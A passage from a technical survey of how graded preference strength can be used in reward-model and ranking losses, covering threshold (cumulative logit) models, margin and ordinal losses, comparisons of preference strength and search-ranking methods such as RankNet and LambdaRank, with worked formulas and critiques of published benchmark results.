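| Predicted | 11.6 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

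The range for a moderate preference is more than three times as wide as the range for a mild one, a difference that coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 would hide. But Agresti also fitted a model that treats every step between neighbouring grades alike, and it matched the data just as well. In that model, the odds in favour of the best ribbon were 3.4 to 1 among mild preferences, 11.5 to 1 among moderate ones and 38.9 to 1 among strong ones, so each step multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Three hundred judgements were too few to show which model is right.

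Agresti also warned against treating repeated judgements by one person as independent. In a soft-drink test, 53 students each compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs. The test statistic for a difference between the drinks was 7.79 with every judgement treated as independent, above the usual significance cut-off of 5.99, but only 3.41 after allowing for the repeated judgements. Preference datasets for reward models also contain many judgements from each annotator, and the training losses treat them all as independent.

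Psychologists have used the same model for personality tests. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018), in *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, asked people to compare how well two statements described them, on a scale from "much more" to "much less". They wanted grades because choosing between two statements gives less information than rating each one, so a questionnaire that only asks for choices needs more items. In a test where respondents had nothing at stake, graded preferences gave results similar to ordinary ratings.

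Each pair of statements in that model has its own thresholds, which is practical in a questionnaire because many people answer the same items. A preference dataset has only a few judgements per pair, so a reward model has to use one set of thresholds for all pairs.

### The margin loss as half of a threshold model

Llama 2's margin loss turns out to be closely related to this model. Write a for the lower threshold of a grade and b for the upper one. The chance that a judge gives this grade or a higher one is

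1 − σ(a − gap) = σ(gap − a).

The negative logarithm of that probability is −log σ(gap − a), which is the margin loss with m = a. Meta's larger margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 therefore amount to four fixed thresholds, and the loss raises the probability of "this grade or higher". These thresholds supply a model of how people grade, which partly answers the objection from Afsharrad and colleagues that the formula lacks one. But the loss uses only half of each label, because a judge who says "slightly better" has also declined to say "better", and the loss does not use that information.

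The full model includes both halves. For any grade between two thresholds, the probability factors into three parts:

P(grade) = σ(gap − a) · σ(b − gap) · (1 − e^(−(b − a))).

Taking the negative logarithm gives the margin loss, a mirror-image term for the upper threshold, and a term that depends only on how wide the range is. The last term stops training from squeezing the two thresholds together. The push on the reward gap is then

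σ(a − gap) − σ(gap − b).

The first part is exactly the push from the margin loss, and the second pulls the gap back down. For a "slightly better" pair with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the pushes are:

| Reward gap | Plain Bradley–Terry | Margin loss, m = 0.5 | Full threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.89 |

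With the full model, the gap settles at 1, the midpoint of the range, even if the pair has only one judgement. The other two losses never penalise a gap for being too large. But the top grade has no upper threshold, so the second part of the push disappears, the loss becomes the margin loss again, and the gaps on "much better" pairs can still grow without limit.

The downward pull is clearest with ties. Chen and colleagues added closely matched pairs to the data used to train translation and summarisation policies. In the translation data, each clear pair combined the best and worst of 32 machine translations of a sentence, and each tied pair combined the two whose quality scores were closest. Adding the tied pairs worsened the results of plain direct preference optimization, which treated the slightly better translation as an ordinary winner. Performance did not fall when the loss treated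 these pairs as ties, under either the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson model.

### One scale for strength and agreement

Even with learned thresholds, the threshold model is limited because it places preference strength and preference probability on the same scale. It must therefore treat a small difference in quality as one that judges often get wrong.

The summary with one spelling mistake breaks this rule. Suppose every judge calls the clean copy slightly better. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, a gap of 1 fits these grades best, but the model then predicts that only 62% of judges will prefer the clean copy, while 20% will have no preference and 18% will prefer the copy with the mistake. A wider gap would raise the predicted share who prefer the clean copy, but it would also predict stronger grades than the judges gave.

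If judges agreed this closely about every pair in the dataset, training could scale up the scores and thresholds together until the noise was negligible. It can't do that for only some pairs, because the model assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, much as the simple version of Thurstone's law does. The model also fits the blunt and gentle replies poorly. If half the judges call one reply much better and half call the other much better, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0, where the model gives each of those grades a probability of only 5%.

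### Fitting thresholds and scores together

Afsharrad and colleagues applied the cumulative logit model to reward-model training, and they call their work the first principled framework for graded preferences in that setting. The statistical model is essentially Agresti's. They added a language model to compute the scores, and they learn the scores and thresholds together.

They tested two losses. The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the grade's probability, as above. The all-threshold loss adds up six logistic penalties, one for each threshold, based on whether the gap is on the correct side. A gap that is wrong by three grades incurs three large penalties. This loss doesn't use a probability for each grade.

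The printed formula for the all-threshold loss mistakenly gives "slightly better" the same penalties as "no preference" and puts "better" where "slightly better" should be. The grades on the negative side are placed correctly. This may be only a misprint, but if the code uses the same formula, the all-threshold results understate what the method can do.

Both losses can cause the same runaway growth as plain Bradley–Terry training. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the gap for every training pair is already in the correct range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. In one set of runs, the thresholds grew throughout training with λ = 0, settled gradually with λ = 0.1 and settled quickly with λ = 1. The rewards stabilised along with the thresholds.

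The choice of λ thus helps to set the scale of the rewards. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the base model and dataset, so developers still have to tune λ, but this is one number instead of a margin for each grade. The penalty applies only to the thresholds, so a sufficiently flexible reward model could still lower its loss by widening the reward gaps on "much better" pairs indefinitely while the thresholds stayed fixed.

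With a light penalty, the thresholds tended to jump between stable values, and the reward scores became less reliable during the jumps. Afsharrad and colleagues excluded versions of the model saved at those times.

### Symmetric thresholds

A developer can let all six thresholds vary independently or make them symmetric around zero, as in the worked example. Symmetry leaves only three to learn. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two answers reverses the grade.

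If real thresholds are asymmetric, the asymmetry can only reflect something about the order of the answers, such as a habit of favouring whichever comes first. One suggested explanation is that people endorse an answer more cautiously than they criticise one, but saying that the first answer is much better than the second is the same judgement as saying that the second is much worse than the first. To account for order effects, Agresti suggested adding a single number that shifts all the thresholds in the same direction, which needs fewer parameters than learning six unrelated thresholds.

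### Results on two benchmarks

The experiments used three base models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) and two of Nvidia's graded datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Each combination produced a RewardBench average and an RM-Bench average, making 12 comparisons between methods. The likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds came first in seven of them. Weighting came first in two, and margins, soft labels and the all-threshold loss in one each. Averaging each method over the six combinations of base model and dataset gives:

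| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Weighted loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Likelihood, asymmetric thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetric version leads by about one or two points. The other two ordinal methods also learn their thresholds from data but do no better than fixed margins or weights. The symmetry constraint therefore seems to matter at least as much as learning the thresholds.

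Each figure comes from training runs with a single random seed, and the results for individual combinations vary widely. With Llama on HelpSteer2, the symmetric version scored 4.1 points higher on RewardBench than the best of the three older methods, but with Zephyr on the same data it scored 3.9 points lower than the best of them. The benchmark tables also have no row for plain Bradley–Terry training, so they don't show whether using the grades helped.

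### Predicting the grade

A model with thresholds also predicts how strong the judge's preference was. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. For comparison, they froze the scores of reward models trained with the three older losses, then fitted thresholds to them.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
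| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

They conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards cannot recover what joint training learns. However, the older methods' results are suspiciously bad. The training and test sets together contain 9,125 pairs, which matches the number Nvidia had before it dropped the 22% whose average grade rounded to zero. Slight preferences make up about a third of Nvidia's full set. If the test pairs have the same mix, always answering "no preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 56% of the time, which is better than any of the three older methods did.

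The likely reason is that the researchers fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. After five passes through the data, a reward model separates its training pairs far more cleanly than new ones, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs don't suit new pairs. With the margin loss, predictions were within one grade on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test and would take little effort, since there are at most six numbers to estimate.

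The jointly trained model clearly learned something about preference strength, because it beat the constant rule by about 8 percentage points at predicting the exact grade and 17 points at coming within one grade. It also overfitted, with exact accuracy falling from 60.2% on training pairs to 29.7% on test pairs. The corresponding model for HelpSteer3 did better, predicting the exact grade for about 55% of validation pairs and coming within one grade for 85%.

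### Are the errors really 87% smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the size of the mistakes that the symmetric likelihood model and a plain Bradley–Terry model made on RewardBench. A mistake is an item where the model scores the wrong answer higher, and its size is the difference between the two scores. The symmetric likelihood model made 282 mistakes with an average size of 0.501, while the Bradley–Terry model made 433 with an average size of 3.827. They present the 87% reduction in average size as evidence of much better calibration.

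The 35% fall in the number of mistakes is substantial, and the comparison is fair. The average sizes of the mistakes are not directly comparable because the two models' scores are on different scales. The threshold penalty restrains the ordinal model's scores, while nothing similar restrains the plain model's. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce the average size of its mistakes to 0.50 without changing any rankings.

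Scale seems to explain most of the difference, because each model's largest mistake was about five times its average. The largest was about 20 for the plain model (5.2 times its average) and 2.5 for the ordinal one (5.0 times). Dividing the plain model's largest mistake by 7.6 would bring it to about 2.6. The distribution of its mistakes might still have a different shape, but these two figures don't show one.

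A measure that doesn't depend on the scale of each model's scores would settle the question, because a confident mistake would then mean the same thing for both models. One could divide the score gap on each misranked pair by the model's typical gap across all pairs. Or one could convert both models' scores into preference probabilities, using the thresholds for the ordinal model and a fitted divisor for the plain one, and compare their calibration errors on held-out pairs.

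### Robustness to wrong grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also added two kinds of noise to the HelpSteer2 training labels, retraining the symmetric model each time. Shift noise moved a label up or down one grade with equal probability. Random noise replaced a label with any of the seven grades.

| Share of labels affected | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
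|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Accuracy barely changed even when every label had shifted by a grade. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned thresholds, which they say absorb systematic bias. But each label moved up or down at random, so the shifts nearly cancelled out over the dataset and added little systematic bias. The shifts also never reversed a preference. A "slightly better" label became either "better" or "no preference", so most labels still identified the right winner, and the benchmarks test only whether the model can pick the winner. A plain Bradley–Terry model might have held up equally well, but the experiment did not include one.

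A bias that all judges share would probably do little harm. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, training could move the thresholds inwards without changing the scores. It is harder to correct for judges who use the scale differently. Suppose one judge says "much better" for any gap above 1.5, while another says "slightly better" for anything between 1 and 3. They would grade a gap of 2 differently, and no single set of thresholds fits them both. If they also see different kinds of prompt, as the two groups of annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference did, the model will learn different reward gaps for preferences of the same strength.

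A possible remedy is to fit separate thresholds for each judge, or for each company that supplies annotators. This adds only three numbers per judge if the thresholds are symmetric, but it requires records of who gave each label. The judges must also see similar mixes of pairs. Otherwise, the labels of a judge who exaggerates can look the same as those of a judge who sees answers that are further apart in quality.

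### Predicting a distribution of quality grades

All these methods give each answer a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead trains a language model to give each answer a probability for every quality grade from 1 to 9. These are the probabilities the model assigns to the nine digits as the next character after the prompt and answer, rescaled to add up to 1. The model's probability of preferring the winner is the chance that a grade drawn from the winner's distribution is higher than one drawn from the loser's, and training raises this chance. When a single score is needed, the model outputs the average grade.

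This design can separate preference strength from preference probability. Suppose one answer always gets a 6 and another always gets a 5. The averages differ by one grade, and the first answer always wins. This case resembles the summary with the spelling mistake. Now suppose the first answer is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5, and the second a 6 or a 4. The averages still differ by one grade, but the first answer wins only 75% of the time, so a single reward gap can't represent both cases.

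Hard labels alone don't teach the model to use the grades this way. The paper proves that moving probability to a higher grade for the winner, or to a lower grade for the loser, never reduces the preference probability. So training pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1, however small the difference between them. The paper presents this as a benefit because it separates good answers from bad ones, but it is the same runaway gap as before, except that it can't exceed eight grades.

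The paper ties the grades to absolute quality by adding labels that mark each answer as bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9), and training the model to concentrate its probability in the matching range. GPT-4o labelled the general data, with manual corrections for wrong answers in mathematics and coding. Six human experts labelled the role-play data, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed.

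The cleanest test of the basic design used one 32-billion-parameter model and changed only the loss. Plain Bradley–Terry training scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks. A smaller model trained on role-play data allows a comparison with the weighted loss, whose weights came from the same quality labels:

| Method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 63.5% | 66.3% |
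| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Distribution over grades | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Distribution over grades, with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

The distribution did about as well without quality labels as weighting did with them. Adding the labels raised the distribution's score by one or two points.

GPT-4o's labels helped less consistently. They raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The paper suggests that the labels may be noisy. That would fit this pattern, because the manual corrections covered only tasks with answers that people could check.

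The paper also reports that the labels cut the expected calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. This error compares the model's confidence that an answer is bad, normal or good with how often it is correct, so it does not measure the calibration of preference probabilities. Accuracy on the same test rose from 81.0% to 90.9%, which by itself would tend to reduce overconfidence. GPT-4o also helped verify the test's labels, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4o.

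## Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Learned thresholds still depend on judges using the grades in the same way. Instead of asking for grades, Chittepu and colleagues show the judge two comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and ask which preference is stronger. Judges who use grades differently will probably still agree that the preference for a correct proof over a wrong one is stronger than a preference between two decent poems.

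If A beat B and C beat D, choosing the first pair as the stronger preference means that r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D). The two pairs can come from different prompts, because the inequality involves only reward gaps.

### How an ordering of differences becomes a scale

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out when such judgements are enough to recover quantities. In one of their examples, a housewife owns none of six household appliances. An experimenter gives her a toaster and a waxer, then offers to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which gain is larger, although she never names an amount. The example assumes that the value of one appliance doesn't depend on which others she has.

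If comparisons of which of two preferences is stronger meet certain conditions, it can be proved that every item has a score and that larger judged differences correspond to larger differences in score. Any two sets of scores that fit the comparisons differ only in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

One condition is that differences add up. Suppose B lies between A and C, and E lies between D and F. If the difference between A and B is no larger than the difference between D and E, and the difference between B and C is no larger than the difference between E and F, then the difference between A and C is no larger than the difference between D and F. Another condition is that for any two items, there is a third halfway between them.

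The midpoints turn the ordering into numbers. The worst answer scores 0 and the best scores 1. If a third answer is further from the best than from the worst, its score is below 0.5. Comparing it with an answer halfway between 0 and 0.5 shows whether it is above or below 0.25, and each further midpoint halves the range again. A set of six appliances can't contain all these midpoints, but Suppes and Winet expect larger collections to come closer to containing them all.

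Comparing preference strengths across prompts gives a reward model's scores the same unit for every prompt, but that unit is arbitrary. Doubling every score keeps the gaps between scores in the same order but changes the preference probabilities they imply. Even perfect comparisons of strength therefore can't calibrate a reward model by themselves.

### Can people make these comparisons?

Chittepu and colleagues call the question "cognitively natural" and base it on MACBETH, a decision-making method that Bana e Costa and Vansnick presented in 1994. A person using MACBETH compares two options at a time and describes in words how much more attractive one is. Linear programs then assign numbers to the options and detect answers that contradict one another.

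MACBETH supports the idea that a numerical scale can be derived from verbal judgements. But it asks people to grade the difference between two options, partly so that they don't have to compare two pairs at once. It is therefore a closer precedent for labels such as "slightly better" than for asking which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues do.

*Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) describes an experiment that tried both kinds of question with disgusting pictures. In one task, participants saw two pairs of pictures and said which pair differed more in how disgusting the pictures were. In the other, they saw one pair and chose one of six grades for how much more disgusting one picture was. The graded task produced scores at least as reliable from far fewer judgements.

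Across several of Reisenzein and Junge's studies, scores derived from judged differences had an average reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for direct ratings. People can evidently rank differences between feelings, although some researchers doubt that they can do so for preferences. Reisenzein and Junge also fitted each participant's thresholds separately, which is rarely practical for a preference dataset with many annotators. Comparing two preferences still has an advantage for such datasets, because the annotators don't need to share a scale.

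Asking which of two preferences is stronger may also cope better with large differences. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, consider the possibility that a large difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Numerical grades for the small differences would then not add up to the grade for the large one, but the order of the differences would still be correct, provided that larger ones still looked larger.

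The drawback is that a judge must read two prompts and four answers to make one binary choice. Chittepu and colleagues use two such choices per preference in their main experiments, so each preference appears in four comparisons on average. Two binary choices carry at most two bits, the same as one rating on a scale of four equally common grades, and the rating requires reading the pair only once. Their claim that these comparisons are "informationally richer" than ratings therefore depends on the ratings being noisy or on judges answering many more questions.

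### The loss step by step

The 1955 theory assumes judgements without noise. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* describes a later method, maximum likelihood difference scaling, which adds random noise to the judge's comparison of the two gaps. If the noise is logistic, the probability of choosing the first pair is σ(gap₁ − gap₂).

Chittepu and colleagues use the same form, with one change:

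loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger pair − fixed copy of the weaker pair's gap).

The model's current gap for the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. If the weaker pair has a gap of 1.5 and the stronger pair a gap of 2, the loss is 0.47, and the push to widen the stronger gap is 0.38, compared with 0.12 under the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

If the weaker gap were not fixed, training could also lower the loss by shrinking it, with a gradient equal in size (0.38) to the one that widens the stronger gap. The weaker gap could even fall below zero. Moving it from 1.5 to −3 would cut the loss to 0.007, but the model would then rank that pair's rejected answer above the preferred one. Chittepu and colleagues therefore block the gradient through the margin, so that each example changes the model only through the stronger pair's scores.

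They also limit the margin to between 0 and 10. The weaker pair in one example can be the stronger pair in another, so larger gaps produce larger margins, which widen the gaps further. In their version for direct preference optimization (DPO), unlimited margins made the loss fluctuate rapidly and sometimes explode. The table shows how the limits affect the margin when the stronger pair has a gap of 2.

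| Weaker pair's gap | Margin used | Push on the stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.9997 |

The lower limit prevents a misranked weaker pair from reducing the push below its Bradley–Terry value.

As a further safeguard, a second copy of the model computes the margins. After each training step, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model, so it reflects roughly the last hundred steps and the margins change gradually. This requires one extra pass through the model for each example.

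Like the basic margin loss, this loss sets no upper limit on the gap for the stronger preference. If judges split evenly over which of two preferences is stronger, difference scaling would make the two gaps equal, but under this loss every vote widens one gap or the other, so both keep growing.

Kaufmann and colleagues prevent weaker preferences from flipping in another way. Their method ranks several comparisons by strength and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. With two comparisons, whose gaps are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the correct ranking is

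e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the weaker preference. It pushes s₂ up, while the first factor pushes it down. With s₁ held at 2, the two balance at s₂ = 1.06, and they balance above zero for any value of s₁. The stronger gap still has no upper limit.

Kaufmann and colleagues don't need to ask judges a new question. They can build rankings from strength labels already in a dataset.

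### Two ways to choose the comparisons

A dataset of 60,000 preferences allows about 1.8 billion comparisons between preferences. Chittepu and colleagues use 120,000 of them and test two ways of choosing them. In random sampling, they draw two preferences at random and label the stronger one. In iterative sampling, they take each preference in turn and match it with two weaker ones.

The choice between random and iterative sampling matters because only the stronger preference in each example gets a push. With random sampling, the strongest preferences get about four pushes each, the median preference gets two and the weakest get almost none. With iterative sampling, nearly every preference gets two. Part of the effect of random sampling is therefore to give strong preferences more weight, and Chittepu and colleagues compare it to scaled Bradley–Terry.

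Random sampling also requires asking real judges far fewer questions, because finding a weaker partner for a preference in the weakest 1% of the dataset would take at least 100 questions on average.

### Results on UltraFeedback

Chittepu and colleagues tested the loss on DPO policies without training a separate reward model, so an answer's score is the policy's implicit reward. They used Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback, with six random seeds. The difference between the UltraFeedback scores of the two answers in each pair determined which preference was stronger. The older methods used the same difference as their margin or weight.

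UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, scored the policies' answers. The last column gives the share of prompts on which it scored a policy's answer higher than plain DPO's.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Linear correlation with score differences | Rank correlation | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.294 | 0.300 | 75.5 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.293 | 0.298 | 75.8 | 54.9% |
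| Dataset's own margins | 71.9% | 0.343 | 0.345 | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Weighted by the dataset's margins | 72.1% | 0.338 | 0.345 | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Comparisons, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.245 | 0.366 | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Comparisons, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.364 | 0.369 | 78.9 | 62.4% |

Random sampling recovered the score differences slightly better than training on those differences directly. Its win rate was 1.1 points higher than with the dataset's own margins, a gap no larger than the reported error ranges. The lead was clearer on AlpacaEval, where the policy's length-corrected win rate was 14.2%, against 12.4% with the dataset's margins. Results were similar for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

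The training comparisons, the "true" margins and the correct answers for the held-out pairs all came from the same model-written scores, which were also used to train UltraRM. The correlations therefore measure how well a policy recovers UltraFeedback's scores, which may differ from how strongly people prefer the answers. Even a correlation of 0.364 accounts for only 13% of the variation in the score differences. Chittepu and colleagues did not measure calibration.

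### Classifying pairs well and writing well

Iterative sampling produced by far the best classifier but generated worse text than random sampling. Its extra accuracy came from pairs with small score differences, and it did worse on pairs with large ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that iterative sampling overfits to weak, noisy preferences.

Real preferences appear to be noisier when they are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about chatbots' use of memory, ten people repeated some of their judgements after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgements were less consistent, so the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better".

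But fitting random noise would lower accuracy on held-out pairs, and accuracy rose by almost nine points. The policy must have learned something systematic about close pairs. This could be a bias in the models that scored UltraFeedback, such as one toward a certain style, which would help on UltraFeedback's test set but not necessarily elsewhere. The RewardBench results fit that explanation. Compared with plain DPO, iterative sampling scored 12 points higher on ordinary chat but 5 points lower on hard chat and 6 points lower on reasoning. Training on weak preferences as often as strong ones can't be the whole cause, because plain DPO does that too.

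Chittepu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation as well. For a linear reward model trained with margins mᵢ on n pairs, they prove that, with high probability,

share of pairs misranked ≤ 1.44 × training loss + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + a term that shrinks as n grows.

Here Λ and R are limits on the size of the model's weights and inputs. Small margins make the middle term large. Iterative sampling has a weaker guarantee because it produces more small margins.

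The theorem assumes that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but Chittepu and colleagues use it to explain results on other data. On UltraFeedback's own test set, where the assumption is closest to true, the method with the weaker guarantee was more accurate. The theorem also requires every margin to be positive, but in practice the lower limit sets some margins to exactly zero, and a single zero makes the bound infinite.

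### Better information or more training?

The new method uses two comparisons per preference, so it trains on twice as many examples as the older ones. To check whether this explained the gains, Chittepu and colleagues gave the older methods a second pass through the full dataset. Accuracy and RewardBench scores fell for all of them, and their best win rate was 59.5%, below the new method's 62.4%. So extra training alone doesn't explain the result on the full dataset.

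It may explain much more on small datasets. With only 7,500 preferences, the win rate depended strongly on the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons per preference | Iterative sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 2 | 68% | 71% |
| 4 | 77% | 77% |
| 8 | 75% | 77% |
| 16 | 69% | 72% |

Training with the dataset's own margins gave a win rate of 60%. The 17-point advantage of random sampling that Chittepu and colleagues highlight comes from runs with at least four times as many examples. With equal numbers of examples, random sampling had a win rate 3 points lower than the dataset's margins, although its accuracy was about 2 points higher.

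Tests with deliberately wrong labels help show how much the strength information contributes. A wrong label changes which preference receives the push, but the push still moves a preferred answer above a rejected one. Chittepu and colleagues reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Under random sampling, labels with 50% noise contain no information about strength. Correlations and win rates fell as noise increased, so correct labels helped. Accuracy fell only marginally with random sampling and rose slightly with iterative sampling.

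In a second test, Chittepu and colleagues reversed labels more often when two preferences were similar in strength. Performance stayed level or improved slightly as the noise increased, and they conclude that the method is robust. But even the lowest noise setting reversed 27% of labels when the two preferences differed by one point. Random sampling's win rate at that setting was 56%, compared with 62.4% in the main experiment. If the set-ups were otherwise the same, the lowest noise setting had already removed most of the benefit.

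Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar check. Even with random strength rankings, their method beat plain Bradley–Terry training on MultiPref's held-out pairs when both were trained for three passes through the data. On RewardBench 2, only informative rankings helped. Some of the accuracy gained from a strength-based loss can thus come from its effect on overfitting.

### Comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1-mini

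The most practical test used 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences. GPT-4.1-mini compared randomly chosen pairs of preferences, and Chittepu and colleagues discarded the ties.

| Method | Accuracy | Linear correlation | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8% | 0.117 | 73.1 | – |
| Dataset's own margins | 61.3% | 0.105 | 73.8 | 56.9% |
| Weighted by the dataset's margins | 64.0% | 0.151 | 73.5 | 50.7% |
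| GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons | 63.0% | 0.141 | 73.6 | 62.2% |

The comparisons barely changed accuracy but raised the win rate by 5.3 points compared with the dataset's margins. On AlpacaEval, they led 11.1% to 10.4%, a difference within the error ranges. The new method again had up to twice as many training examples, and the second-pass check covered only the full dataset. With 7,500 preferences, going from one comparison per preference to two had raised the win rate by 14 points, so the extra examples could explain the whole advantage here.

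The labelling instructions also mix up the strength of a preference with how different the answers are, because they define a weak preference as one between two very similar answers. A blunt reply and a gentle one can be equally good but very different, so GPT-4.1-mini might call a preference between them strong.

None of these experiments had people judge which of two preferences was stronger. The experiments show that a model can learn from such comparisons, but they don't test the main reason for collecting them, which is that people should make them more consistently than they assign grades.

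## Copying a teacher's score gaps in search ranking

In most of the experiments on comparing preferences, preference strength came from numerical scores written by language models. A more direct way to use such scores is to train a student model to reproduce the difference between the teacher's scores for two answers. Search engineers, who had already faced many of the same choices about labels and losses, developed this method for ranking documents. They also found that a model can rank documents well even when its scores have no absolute meaning.

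### Relevance grades and three kinds of loss

A search engine scores each document for the user's query and sorts the documents by score. Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that trains these scoring models. The training data usually comes from people who grade how well each document answers a query, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (an excellent match). Web30K, a public dataset, has about 119 graded documents per query. Just over half of the documents have grade 0, and fewer than 1% have grade 4.

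Each grade applies to a single document, just as each helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 applies to a single response. The strength of a preference between two documents is therefore the difference between their grades.

*Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* divides the usual losses into three families. A pointwise loss fits each document's score to its own grade, for instance by minimising (score − grade)². A pairwise loss takes two documents with different grades and pushes the better one's score above the other's. A listwise loss uses all the documents for a query at once. The most common listwise loss converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

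share of document i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ).

Training moves each share towards the document's fraction of the total grade. If three documents have grades 4, 2 and 2, the target shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, which puts the first score log 2, or 0.69, above the others. Pointwise regression fits the grades themselves, the listwise loss fits their ratios, and the usual pairwise loss uses only which grade is higher.

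### RankNet and its target probabilities

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a neural network with a pairwise loss. The loss is the same one that developers now use for Bradley–Terry reward models, except that each pair can have a target probability P:

loss = −P · gap + log(1 + e^gap).

This is another form of the soft-label loss, with a target of 0.5 for ties. Burges and colleagues suggested measuring the targets by asking several people about each pair.

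They also worked out which sets of targets are consistent. Score gaps add up, so if A should beat B 75% of the time (a gap of 1.10) and B should beat C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2.20 and A should beat C 90% of the time. In a ranked list, choosing a probability for each pair of neighbours fixes the probability for every other pair. With ten documents and 60% for each pair of neighbours, the first should beat the last 97% of the time. The same constraint applies to the soft labels that Apple used. If one answer is "slightly better" than a second, and the second is "slightly better" than a third, Apple's 75% targets imply 90% for the first against the third, but no single grade on Apple's scale has that target.

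Burges and colleagues used targets of 0 or 1 in nearly all their experiments. The exception was a test on artificial data, where adding about 20,600 tied pairs to 101,900 others changed accuracy from 69.0% to 68.8%. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010), a later overview, again assumes that the right order is certain. A pair with grades 4 and 0 then has the same target as a pair with grades 1 and 0, so search engineers were discarding preference strength long before reward-model developers did.

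### LambdaRank and the top of the list

RankNet treats every misordered pair alike, but people mostly read the first few results. In an example from Burges, moving the top relevant document down three places and another relevant document up five reduces the number of misordered pairs from 13 to 11, even though the first result is now worse.

Search researchers therefore use measures that favour the top of the list, most often normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Its numerator is

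DCG = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(1 + position).

Dividing by the highest DCG possible for the query gives a value between 0 and 1. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

LambdaRank multiplies RankNet's gradient for each pair by the amount NDCG would change if the two documents swapped places. The table shows this weight before it is divided by the ideal DCG, which is the same for all pairs within a query.

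| Grades of the two documents | In positions 1 and 2 | In positions 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 5.54 | 0.18 |
| 4 and 3 | 2.95 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

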